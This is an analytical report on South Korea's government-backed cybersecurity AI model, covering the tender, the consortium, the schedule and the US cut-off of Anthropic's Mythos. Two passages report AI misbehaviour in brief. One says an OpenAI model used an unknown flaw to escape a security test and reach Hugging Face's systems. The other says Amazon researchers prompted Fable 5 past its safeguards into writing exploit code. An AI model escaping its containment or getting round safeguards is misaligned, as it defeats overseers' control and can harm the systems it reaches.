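# South Korea's plan for a security-focused AI model for the public sector

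## What the government announced in July 2026

South Korea is developing an AI model that specialises in cybersecurity, and its government wants public bodies to use it first. The Ministry of Science and ICT runs the project. A consortium led by Naver Cloud, the cloud and AI arm of the internet portal Naver, won the work in September 2026 and has until July 2027 to finish it. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, set out the plan in two statements, four days apart, in July 2026.

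Bae made the first announcement on 16 July, at a policy briefing chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) quotes him in English as saying, "We are pushing to create an AI model specialising in cybersecurity within this year." The plan was to train the country's existing sovereign models further on security data. Sovereign AI here means AI that a country can build, run and keep using without another country's permission. Dependence on other countries was a live concern in Seoul after the US government briefly restricted exports of several advanced models.

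The president had asked about Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that can find security flaws very quickly. According to *정부, 한국 독자 '보안 특화' AI 모델 개발한다* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report, Bae conceded that Korea's own models, at their present level, would struggle to meet the threat. He proposed training a Korean model further on security data to specialize it in security, and also starting work on a frontier model, meaning a general model among the most capable in the world. He wanted both because Mythos is itself a general frontier model, not a security product. The president added that the country had to prepare as if it had no access to Mythos.

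The second statement came on 20 July, at a press conference in Sejong for Bae's first anniversary in office. According to the Korea Times article *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee, 2026), Bae said the ministry had concluded that, with today's technology, it could train the country's existing models on security data and "vulnerability scenarios" to find a wide range of flaws. Development would begin, and public bodies would be the first to use the model, by the end of December. The ministry would assess whether deployment to private companies was possible in late 2026 or early 2027. Bae said a rival to Mythos would need far more money, and the government had not decided whether to spend it. *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과"* (서, 2026), which covers the same press conference but does not mention the security model, also reports that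 Bae was still trying to persuade others in the government to support the frontier plan.

### Promise and headline

Taken literally, the July statements commit the ministry only to starting development in the second half of 2026 and to a first use somewhere in the public sector by 31 December. In the reported remarks, Bae did not name a public body, set a level of performance or say that the model would be complete by then.

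The Korean wording is even looser. In 김's account of the ministry's plan for the second half of the year, the ministry intends to "pursue" (추진) the development and distribution of the model during that period. The deadline applies only to pursuing this work, so the ministry could meet it by issuing a tender and signing a contract by December, whether or not anyone can use the model by then.

English-language coverage made the plan sound firmer. Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end* reports that the government plans to "launch" the model by the end of 2026, and the Korea Times headline uses the same verb. The headlines alone suggest a finished model by year-end, but Bae, quoted in the Korea Times article, spoke of beginning development and of a first application.

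On 22 July, two days after the press conference, the ministry opened a call for proposals. 방 (2026), in *정부, 보안특화 AI 내년 7월까지 개발*, reported that the model would appear in July 2027. MLex's *South Korea starts project to develop homegrown AI cybersecurity model* (2026), which summarises the official statement, describes the project in terms of a long-term strategy.

The model could be first used in 2026 and finished in 2027 if a public body takes an early version, but the schedule left little time for that. The ministry picked the winner on 3 September, and 김 (2026), in *보안 특화모델 참여 보안기업들 "역할 아직 분배 안해"*, reported the same day that the security companies in the consortium had not yet divided up the roles. A week later, LG CNS, the IT services company that manages the project jointly with Naver Cloud, said in an interview with 서 (2026), in *[인터뷰] LG CNS "보안 특화 AI, 글로벌 모델 100% 성능 목표"* that it aims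 to demonstrate by the end of the year, before the model is finished, that the technology can help with real security work. LG CNS is also considering a trial in telecommunications first, followed by public bodies and banks.

A demonstration of that kind would not match what Bae said on 20 July unless a public body ran the model on its own systems. 박 (2026), in *[사이버보안, 패러다임 전환]〈3〉보안 특화 AI, 사업화 청사진 마련해야*, set out a schedule in late November that has a field trial in June 2027 and nothing in the public sector before it. No public body was known to have used the model by early December 2026.

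The government had already said on 8 May that it would push for "AI security specialized models", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Responds to 'Mythos Security Shock'* (2026). Later that month it spoke of moving the country's information security to an independent AI-based system "next year", a date that The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Launch Joint Public-Private System for AI Cyber Threats* (2026) carried in its headline. In July, Bae added the method, the public sector as first user and the end-of-year deadline. That deadline looks doubtful, and the date given in May fits the tender better.

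### What a security model does

LG CNS described the work as detecting attacks, analysing vulnerabilities (flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can use) and responding to intrusions.

Suppose a district office has a website where residents look up a permit by its number, and the site's code puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. An attacker can type a command instead of a number, and the database will run it and return everyone's records. A security model given the website's source code should identify the faulty line and explain how an attack on it would work.

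After an attack, the evidence is in the logs, the records that servers keep of requests and logins. These can run to millions of lines, nearly all of them harmless. The model's job is to find the few suspicious ones, such as a permit "number" four hundred characters long, followed twenty minutes later by a night-time login from an account that had never been active at night. Put in order, these traces show where the attacker got in, which machines they reached next and what data they took. To help with the repair, the model can propose a rewritten query that treats the visitor's entry purely as data, and a list of passwords to change.

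Security companies already sell tools for parts of this work, but the ministry wants a more general model that companies and agencies can build into many different services, according to *LG CNS, '사이버보안 특화 AI' 도전장⋯SKT·네이버클라우드와 3파전?* (최, August 2026). A model that can explain how to break into the permit database can also help someone do it. Bae warned on 16 July that AI makes it easy both to find vulnerabilities and to exploit them.

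### Models, training and chips

The ministry calls what it is buying a foundation model, which is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. 최 gives the example of ChatGPT, a service built on the foundation model GPT. EXAONE, from the research company LG AI Research, is the foundation model for LG's services.

The Naver Cloud consortium plans models in the "700B class", or about 700 billion parameters, according to *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정…공격·방어 '투트랙' 개발* (김, 2026). Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. A larger count does not by itself make a model better at security.

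Training has two broad stages. The first, pre-training, takes the most computing power. The model learns language, facts and programming from a very large body of data, typically by predicting the next piece of text. ETRI, a government-funded research institute, has been pre-training a model on the 100-billion-parameter scale with the company NC AI. The second stage, post-training, adapts the model to particular tasks. One form is fine-tuning, in which developers continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A security example might pair faulty code with a description of the flaw and a corrected version. LG CNS planned to clean, label and standardise such data to train EXAONE. Another form is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

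This work runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. The ministry is providing the security model project with 256 Nvidia B200 GPUs for ten months.

Bae's timetable depended on the difference between the two stages. On 20 July he was talking about fine-tuning models that Korea already had, which skips the slowest and most expensive part of the work and makes a first version within months believable. But the result also depends on the quality of the underlying model, because fine-tuning on security data cannot easily make up for weak general ability in reading code or reasoning through a long problem. On 16 July, Bae had told the president that the Korean models were not strong enough as they stood.

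### The independent foundation model programme

The models Bae had in mind come largely from an earlier competition, the independent foundation model programme. The ministry invited entries in June 2025 to find a "Korean-style ChatGPT". According to the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches 'National AI Team' Recruitment*, it wanted a model with at least 95% of the performance of the latest global models. In return, it offered a supply of GPUs that would grow to more than 1,000, as well as up to 2 billion won a year towards the pay of researchers from abroad.

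In August 2025 the ministry chose five consortia to build language models with purely domestic technology, according to The Korea Times (2025) in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. They were led by Naver, LG, the start-up Upstage, the mobile operator SK Telecom and the games company NC. By December the ministry wanted an independent model that would rank among the world's top ten in 2026, be open source and free for others to use, and run in public services, as The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office* reported. The national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists securing AI models as one of its twelve areas of strategy.

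The ministry ran the programme as a knockout. By February 2026 only LG AI Research, Upstage and SK Telecom remained of the original five, and an additional call had brought in a new team, Motif Technologies, as DigitalToday reported. Naver Cloud and NC AI were out. The three older teams had until the end of June to develop their next models and Motif until the end of July, with a review in early August, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI" (Comprehensive)*. ("Dokpamo" is the programme's Korean nickname.)

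When Bae spoke of existing models in mid-July, three teams had just finished their development period, the fourth was still working, and the ministry had yet to hold its second review. The candidates included LG's EXAONE, SK Telecom's A.X K series and Upstage's Solar Open series. Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X also existed, outside the competition. On 27 August, 서 (2026) reported in *SKT·업스테이지, '사이버 보안 특화 AI' 개발 맞손…보안 9개사 참여* that SK Telecom and Upstage were two of the three teams that passed the second review.

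Naver Cloud's exit is awkward because the company later won the security contract. The ministry reportedly eliminated it in January 2026 because its entry used foreign components. The date fits, since the three surviving teams began their next round of development that month. The reason is unconfirmed, but in February the ministry said it would divide the "independence" category into finer criteria for the next review, which suggests that the first round had raised questions about how Korean a model has to be.

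Whatever the reason, it did not keep Naver Cloud out of the security model project. The July call was open to any Korean company, university or research institute in AI or cybersecurity. It asked for a model built on independent Korean technology, but by 방's account independence was not a separate judging criterion. The criteria were technical ability and experience, development goals, and market potential and wider effects. Naver Cloud also had a partner that had survived the first round. *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'* (최, 2026) reported that it joined forces with the LG companies on the day the bidding closed. The winning bid could therefore draw on both EXAONE and HyperCLOVA X. If Naver's model did rely on foreign parts, the new project raises the same question of what counts as sovereign.

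### Timeline

- 16 July 2026: Bae says at President Lee's briefing that the ministry is pushing to create a cybersecurity model within the year.
- 20 July: Bae says development will begin and the public sector will get a first use of the model before the end of the year.
- 22 July: The ministry opens the call for proposals, with a final review in July 2027.
- 26 August: Bidding closes, five days later than first planned, with two consortia in the race.
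- 3 September: The ministry selects Naver Cloud's consortium over SK Telecom's and plans to sign a contract that month, The Korea Herald reports.
- 10 September: LG CNS's plan for a demonstration before the end of the year appears in print.
- 22 November: 박 reports that development began in September, with a first review due in February 2027, a field trial in June and the final review in July.

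## Why South Korea wants a security model of its own

In July, Bae and President Lee justified the project by saying that AI has made attacks easier and that Korea cannot count on having foreign models when it needs to defend itself. Public bodies have another reason, because security work exposes data they do not want to send abroad. There is evidence for all three reasons, but only the uncertain access to foreign models is a clear reason for Koreans to train their own.

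### The threat

The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) counted 1,887 reported intrusions in 2024 and 2,383 in 2025, a rise of about 26%. The figures come from *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵*, a plan that the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) issued in February 2026. They are a rough guide, because they leave out intrusions that went unnoticed or unreported, and a break-in at a small web shop counts as much as one at a national phone network.

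Several major hacking cases in 2025 added to the alarm. Attackers breached the mobile operator SK Telecom in April, its rival KT in September and the online retailer Coupang in November. In October the interior ministry acknowledged that hackers had also broken into the government's administrative network.

A single attack on SK Telecom compromised its USIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to the network. *SK Telecom resumes sign-ups after hacking fallout, braces for subsidy showdown* (Jie, 2025) reports that the company took on no new subscribers for 50 days while it replaced cards, and that it lost more than 500,000 users.

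KT and Coupang are better evidence that the existing checks catch little. Like SK Telecom, both held the state's certificate for information security management, had appointed a security chief and published what they spent on security. Assessors award the certificate using an 80-item checklist and return once a year. The committee complains that this tests a company's procedures but does little to show whether an attacker could get in today.

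The breach of the administrative network matters most for this project because public bodies are meant to be the model's first users. These bodies answer to a different supervisor, the National Intelligence Service. It tests security and network equipment before they install it and inspects them every year. According to the committee, those checks do little to track new flaws that appear once a system is running.

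The committee gives dates for the breaches but no causes, so it is unclear whether an AI model could have prevented any of them. If the attackers used a software flaw, a model that had read the code beforehand might have found it. If they logged in with a stolen password, the code may have had no flaws, and a model would have had to spot the intruder in the logs. That is harder, because a thief with a valid login looks much like an employee. A tool that tests live systems every day would fill a gap left by yearly checklists, so it is plausible that a model would have helped, though none of these cases shows that it would have.

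The 2025 breaches also do not show that AI has made attackers more dangerous. They happened before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, in April 2026. The committee does not attribute any of them to AI, but it warns that attackers can now automate the search for flaws and the writing of attack code, and can take over tens of thousands of systems in tens of minutes, while defenders need weeks to deal with one incident.

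The better evidence is from 2026. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during a security test, one of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to 이 (2026), in *[K-미토스②] 앤트로픽이 당긴 방아쇠…막오른 국산 AI 보안 경쟁*. In October, KISA's president, Lee Sang-jung, told the National Assembly that Mythos had shown both that AI-driven hacking could become real and what AI-driven defence might look like, according to 방 (2026), in *KISA 원장 "AI 대전환 맞아 새로운 보안 위협 직면"*.

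Korea already finds more flaws than it fixes, which is the strongest objection to the argument from the threat. In 2025 members of the public reported 2,525 vulnerabilities to a reward scheme run by the ministry and KISA. KISA passed them to the companies concerned, which have no duty to repair them, and only three ever became public. Korean law also treats probing a live network as illegal intrusion, even when the hacker means to help. A model that found a few thousand more flaws would add to the backlog of unfixed ones.

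The committee therefore proposed changing the rules so that organisations would publish terms under which outside researchers may test their systems at any time, and would then have to fix what the researchers found, perhaps within 90 days. One of its examples is a 2016 US Defense Department pilot, in which 1,410 hackers found 138 valid flaws in 24 days for $75,000. The department had been paying security firms more than $1 million for an audit. AI has only a supporting role in the plan, as a platform to help small organisations analyse and verify the flaws reported to them.

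The reply has limits, though, because AI tools have already found serious flaws in Korean public-sector software. The security company Theori leads an alliance called Project Canopy, which checks software of public importance for free. In a trial, it found hundreds of serious flaws in the government's standard software framework for online services and in schools' internal systems, according to 윤 (2026), in *"미국산 AI 차단에 날벼락"…韓 보안 진영, 독자 'AI 방패' 만든다*. The alliance writes patches as well as reports, and Theori's chief executive, Park Se-jun, wants to cut the time between finding and fixing a flaw from 90 days to about seven.

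Canopy achieved this with a mix of models, a month before the ministry opened its tender. Its results are a good reason to use AI in defence and to pay people to do the repairs, but they are a reason to build a Korean model only if Korea might lose access to foreign ones.

### How Korea gained and lost Mythos

Anthropic did not put Mythos on general sale because it feared that malicious hackers would misuse the model. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to Mythos so they can find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Bae had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a summit in India in February to discuss cooperation on AI safety, and the ministry stayed in contact with the company through the spring.

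On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. 권하영 of the news agency Yonhap listed four Korean members: SK Telecom, the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, and KISA, the only public body among them. SK Telecom announced its entry on 4 June (박, 2026, *SKT, 앤트로픽 '프로젝트 글래스윙' 합류…미토스 접근 권한 획득*).

On 9 June, a week after the expansion, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, has strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

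The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to cut off access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

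Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called the finding minor because weaker models on the market could identify the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that view, but it did name the models it had tested.

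The Korean members lost less than the headlines suggested. 권하영 reported on 14 June that they had permission to use Mythos but had not yet put it to real use. No Korean defence stopped working that weekend, but the members did lose the chance to search their own systems with the strongest tool then available, before attackers had anything like it.

SK Telecom may have lost access to Mythos earlier and for a different reason. The Washington Post reported on 15 June that US officials had come to the issue through Anthropic's list of Mythos users. Anthropic had given them 111 names and then added more without promptly telling them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* (2026). The officials found that the additions included a Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China. Wired later identified it as SK Telecom and reported that the White House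 had ordered Anthropic to revoke the company's access days before the general ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's Mythos controversy*.

*앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다"* (서, 2026) reported that SK Telecom denied any connection with China. KT and LG Uplus, the other two big operators, also denied involvement. The suspicion is based on claims by anonymous officials. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company. If Wired is right, though, a Korean company lost its access through a decision about that company alone, and lifting the general ban would not necessarily reverse that decision.

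American users regained access first. On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

Mythos 5 did not return to everyone at the same time. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. A day later, neither the ministry nor SK Telecom could add anything to Anthropic's announcement, and it was unclear when the Korean members would get the model back, according to 안세준 of iNews24. By early December 2026 there was still no public confirmation that they had.

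### How much the cut-off proves

Calls for sovereign AI grew louder within days. Ha Jung-woo, the president's former senior secretary for AI, wrote that the same thing could happen again at any time and that Korea needed its own capability for emergencies, alongside cooperation abroad. By 20 June the government was considering a "Korean Mythos", according to 윤. In mid-July, after the controls had ended, President Lee still warned against a situation in which another country guards Korea's security and then suddenly opens the door, 이 reported.

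The controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, but on 1 July the Korean members of Glasswing still had no date for the return of Mythos. Fable 5 does not make up for the loss of Mythos, because Anthropic designed its safeguards to block many security requests, including some harmless ones. The filter that Anthropic added in June to end the dispute blocks more of them.

Eighteen days is also a long outage in this field, more than twice the seven days in which Canopy hopes to find and close a hole. A public body cannot plan around an outage whose length even the supplier cannot predict. When Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June, its head of international business said he was confident that the models would be back within a few days, according to Shin, in *Anthropic: "Export Controls Will Be Lifted Soon"*. They came back two weeks later.

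A harder objection to answer is that Korean defenders could still use strong tools throughout June. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, and in Anthropic's tests its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws in Amazon's report. These models were probably better than the domestic ones that Bae described to the president a month later as too weak for the threat.

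The value of a Korean fallback depends on how much Washington withholds. Even a mediocre Korean model is worth having if Washington bars every model, but if it bars only the newest, the Korean one has to beat the foreign models still on sale to give anyone a reason to switch. The June order barred only the newest. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called it an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. That makes a wider ban easier to imagine. The access argument is strongest under such a ban, but none has been imposed.

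The ministry did not act as though it expected a lasting break. On 18 June, during the cut-off, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on AI safety and cybersecurity. The two sides agreed to study how AI affects attack and defence, test models for safety and misuse in Korean, and share threat information quickly. They will also look for vulnerabilities together, including in the financial sector, and Anthropic will work with Korea's AI Safety Institute on testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대* (김, 2026) adds that the government already had partnerships with Nvidia, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

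The agreement is good evidence that the relationship survived, but it is a poor substitute for access because none of the terms that 김 reports guarantees Korea the use of any model. Anthropic could hardly have offered such a guarantee, since the order had just locked out the company's own foreign staff. The other partners do little to spread the risk. All of them are American companies or belong to one, so the US government could issue the same kind of order to each.

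The project's GPUs come from Nvidia, a US company, and the US government can restrict exports of chips as well as models. The companies building the model also rely on Anthropic in their daily work. Naver has given Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to its entire engineering organisation, and LG CNS is rolling out Claude to thousands of employees, as Shin reported. Sovereign AI covers building a model as well as running it, so the project does not strictly qualify as sovereign.

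The project would still depend on American technology, but losing access to it would do damage more slowly. If the United States banned GPU sales to Korea, those already in a Korean data centre would keep working, and so would a finished model running on them. The ban would hurt the next model and, later, the replacement of worn-out hardware. Losing Claude Code would slow the engineers down without disabling anything they had already built. By contrast, access to a model that runs on an American company's servers can end the same evening, as it did with Mythos. Korea also has some bargaining power over chips. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reported calls for the country to use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage.

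The access argument holds despite the objections, but in a narrower form than its supporters usually give it. A defence has to work on the day a supplier refuses access, when an agreement or a later apology is no help. The same standard applies to the Korean model, which protects nobody until public bodies have installed it, connected it to their systems and trained staff to act on its findings. The final review is not due until July 2027. If the US government had repeated its order in the autumn of 2026, Korea would have been about as exposed as it was in June.

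### Data that should not leave the country

The source code and logs that a security model reads are sensitive. Logs may hold residents' personal details, and the model probably also needs a map of the network to investigate a break-in. The results are even more sensitive, because a list of unrepaired flaws in a government system would help someone attack it.

With a foreign online model, all of this passes through another company's computers, and some of it may stay there. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and stop attempts to get round the safeguards. The company admitted that the policy was a drawback for customers. The precaution makes sense, but it would leave a record of a public body's weak points on a foreign system for a month.

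Another worry is that the supplier's own government could learn of flaws in Korean systems. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to notify US authorities of significant patterns of misuse and to take part in a US government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Neither promise commits it to handing over a Korean agency's code. But an agency testing its own defences sends requests that look much like an attacker's, and it cannot see how the company will classify them. Governments also have reasons to keep the flaws they learn of secret. The committee cites the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which hackers reached 150 countries through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had found but not disclosed.

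Suppliers can meet part of this concern. Anthropic's head in Korea told reporters in June that the company would look at options for data residency, which would let customers choose the country where their data is stored. This would not change which company runs the service or which government can give that company orders, and the June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

To keep its data secret, a public body needs a model that runs on machines it controls, often on a network with no internet connection. A Korean model could run there, but so could any model with open weights, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters for download. An agency could install such a model from abroad today without sending any data out of the building. A Korean-trained model has an advantage here only if the agency distrusts what a foreign developer may have trained into its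 model, which is a separate concern from data leaving the country.

Keeping data in South Korea does not guarantee secrecy. SK Telecom, KT, Coupang and the interior ministry were all Korean organisations running their own systems when hackers got in. If Naver Cloud ran the security model as a central service for many public bodies, it would gather their code, logs and details of their unrepaired flaws in one place, which would be more useful to an attacker than any single agency's network.

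## Who is building it, on what terms and by when

The ministry ran the tender with the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), a public agency it supervises. The call of 22 July offered a single winner ten months of GPU time, which 방 valued at about 20 to 30 billion won. Each bidder had to propose how it would develop the model, how many services based on the model it would demonstrate, and in which fields.

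The ministry said that AI was changing quickly and that it wanted to use available GPUs without delay. An open brief saved time because officials did not need to write a detailed specification first. It also let the winner set many of its own targets. A separate committee reviews the work every five months and checks, among other things, whether the team has met its goals.

### From three bidders to two

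Three groups were preparing bids by 12 August, when 최 gave the extended deadline of 26 August. LG CNS planned to bid with LG AI Research and the mobile operator LG Uplus, and to build only on EXAONE. Naver Cloud had signed up Theori and several other security companies. SK Telecom's partners included the antivirus maker AhnLab.

On the closing day, the LG companies joined Naver Cloud, and Upstage joined SK Telecom. 박 (2026), in *네이버·LG vs SKT·업스테이지…보안 특화 AI 경쟁 본격화*, suggests that Upstage's move helped prompt LG and Naver Cloud to team up. Each side now had two foundation models, so the ministry received stronger bids but fewer of them.

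Some of the new partners were still competing against each other in the independent foundation model programme, where LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had just reached the third round. An official estimated that renting GPUs for that round would cost about 40 billion won per team over six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. Per month, that is at least twice what the security model project receives. LG AI Research now benefits from both projects, and any improvement it makes to EXAONE in the foundation model programme should also help the security model.

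Naver Cloud had more at stake in this tender. After the ministry eliminated it from the independent programme, the company stayed out of another government project, "AI for All" (모두의 AI), to concentrate on security, while SK Telecom was trying to win all three projects.

### Why Naver Cloud won

Outside experts in AI and cybersecurity read both proposals and heard both teams present them. They applied the criteria from the July call and also judged how feasible each team's strategy and goals were.

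The ministry gave two main reasons for its decision on 3 September. Naver Cloud had assembled a large consortium of companies, universities and research institutes with strong technical experience. The judges also liked its plan to use several AI agents and a harness, software that connects a model to tools and lets it carry out a task in several steps. Money Today's *Naver Cloud Consortium Wins Government's 'Security-Specialized AI' Project* describes a design in which the agents divide the security work and the harness coordinates them.

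Naver Cloud's chief executive, Yuwon Kim, credited the win to the consortium's AI infrastructure and data as well as its security expertise, according to Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026). The infrastructure probably helped, since a bidder that owns thousands of GPUs can credibly promise more, but it is hard to say how much. The ministry disclosed average marks and the gaps between first and last place for the August review of the independent programme. The published reasons for the security award include no marks, so SK Telecom may have lost narrowly or by a long way.

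SK Telecom's consortium had 13 institutions, including AhnLab, SK Shieldus and Raon Secure. The ministry chose only one team, so the project excludes these companies and the attack data they have gathered from their own customers.

### The members and their work

Reports of the consortium's size differ on whether they count Naver Cloud itself. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) counts only its 32 partner companies and institutions, while MLex's *Naver Cloud consortium selected to build South Korea's cybersecurity AI model* (2026) includes Naver Cloud and gives 33. Another nine bodies cooperate with the consortium without belonging to it, for a total of 42, according to 장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것*, an interview with two Naver Cloud executives.

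One of the nine is probably the National Security Research Institute, a state body that develops security technology. 최 named it among the bid's supporters in August, but it is not on the list of members that 김 published on 3 September. Naver Cloud later described it as an outside institution that might check the model.

The table sorts the members as 김's list does. It has 32 names, including Naver Cloud. Counting Korea University's two laboratories separately would give the official total of 33.

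| Type of member | Number | Who they are | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead company | 1 | Naver Cloud | Runs the project and trains the defence model |
| AI and IT companies | 6 | LG CNS, LG AI Research, LG Uplus, HyperAccel, VIDraft, Trillion Labs | LG AI Research trains the attack model; LG CNS prepares data and tests; LG Uplus supplies telecoms data |
| Security companies and the Financial Security Institute | 14 | Theori, S2W, SANDS Lab, AI Spera, Logpresso, Wins Technet and others | Supply data, help with post-training and connect the model to security products |
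| Prospective users | 3 | Korea Aerospace Industries, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, KEPCO KDN | Provide places to try out the model |
| Universities and research institutes | 8 or 9 | KAIST, Seoul National University, POSTECH, KISTI and others | Help with post-training and evaluate the model |

Naver Cloud said it chose the security companies based more on function than size. It first listed the kinds of protection the model would have to work with, such as software that watches individual computers for signs of attack and devices that block suspicious network traffic, and then looked for a company strong in each.

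It planned to divide the 33 members into four working groups:

- data analysis and processing
- model training
- evaluation and verification
- demonstration and wider adoption

Naver Cloud and LG AI Research lead the training. Security companies and universities help with post-training by building reinforcement learning environments and developing agents. Universities and the Financial Security Institute evaluate performance and safety. Some universities could therefore evaluate a model that they or their partners helped train, which makes outside evaluation important.

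LG CNS brings a red team, which attacks systems to test them, and a blue team, which defends them. Naver Cloud has run its models inside the closed networks of nuclear power and finance customers, according to Financial News' *NAVER Cloud to Develop Government’s ‘Cybersecurity-Specialized AI’... Supported with 256 GPUs* (2026).

Most of the security companies appear to be responsible for supplying data. On the day of the award, SANDS Lab told 김 that it expected to do this and was waiting for Naver Cloud's plan. Wins Technet said it would supply records from firewalls and other network equipment, with identifying details removed. It also plans to show how different devices register the same attack. S2W expected to cover threat intelligence, or information about attackers and their methods, and to help check the model. Naver Cloud mentioned the four working groups in an interview six days after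 the award, so the consortium had at least an outline of who would do what by the second week of September.

### What the government pays for

The government's support consists of GPU time. The consortium gets 256 GPUs for five months and can keep them for another five, depending on a mid-term review.

Naver Cloud plans to use these GPUs mainly for post-training and preparing data. Once the model works, the consortium's companies will share the GPUs to connect it to their own security products and test it. Sung Nako, who heads AI technology at Naver Cloud, told 장 that the company would not split the GPUs among start-ups to train their own models.

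The review gives the ministry less leverage over the project than one might expect from the two-part arrangement, because the government supplies under 6% of the GPUs. Naver Cloud has committed 4,000 of its own and LG another 256, so the companies could continue if the ministry took its GPUs back in February. If they failed the review, losing their official status and their head start with public-sector customers would probably hurt them more, since those are the winner's main advantages.

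Three larger sums that appear in coverage of the project are separate from its budget. According to 장, the government has secured 50 billion won to build a base for training cybersecurity AI. For 2027, it plans to spend 55 billion won on developing technology for an "AI Cyber Shield Dome" and 70 billion won on services that help small and medium-sized companies deal with AI threats.

Only the first sum could plausibly pay for the consortium's GPUs. Its purpose fits, and it is large enough to cover the 20 to 30 billion won that 방 estimated. But this is unconfirmed, and in July the ministry said the GPUs were already available to it, which suggests that they came from an existing stock. The two sums for 2027 are for other work, although a finished model might find customers through the programme for smaller companies.

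Further money for the model itself is less certain. In July the ministry said only that it would consider follow-up support from 2027. By September, 장 was reporting that follow-up projects to improve the model and spread its use would start in 2027, but gave no amount.

### The schedule and the July promise

The ministry has kept the first part of Bae's July promise, to begin development in 2026. Development officially started in September, after Naver Cloud had begun pre-training on its own GPUs.

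The second part, a first use in the public sector by the end of the year, does not fit the project's own schedule. According to Han (2026), in *Naver Cloud and LG Corp. Take on 'Reader-Secure AI'*, the government plans to release an interim model five months after the start, which points to February 2027, the month of the first review. Even the interim model would come at least a month after Bae's deadline, and the field trials in June would come five months after it.

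Kim Jin-hwi, who leads Naver Cloud's security strategy, said in September that field trials were the company's top priority and that it was preparing the model to go into service as soon as the project ended, which would be in the summer of 2027.

If the ministry wants a public body to try an early version in December, it could choose one from the consortium. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power and KEPCO KDN are state-owned, and KISTI is a government-funded research institute. LG CNS could hold its year-end demonstration at any of the three. But a few weeks of testing by an organisation that is helping to build the model would be a limited version of what Bae announced. No such demonstration was publicly known by early December.

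The end of the schedule is tight too. The consortium plans trials in seven sectors, from power and finance to defence and aerospace, due to start only about a month before the final review. If a trial at a power company shows that the model raises too many false alarms, there will be little time to retrain it. A ten-month period starting in September would also end around the end of June or in July, so the security companies could lose the government's GPUs just when they need them for the trials, unless they start connecting their products to the interim model in the spring.

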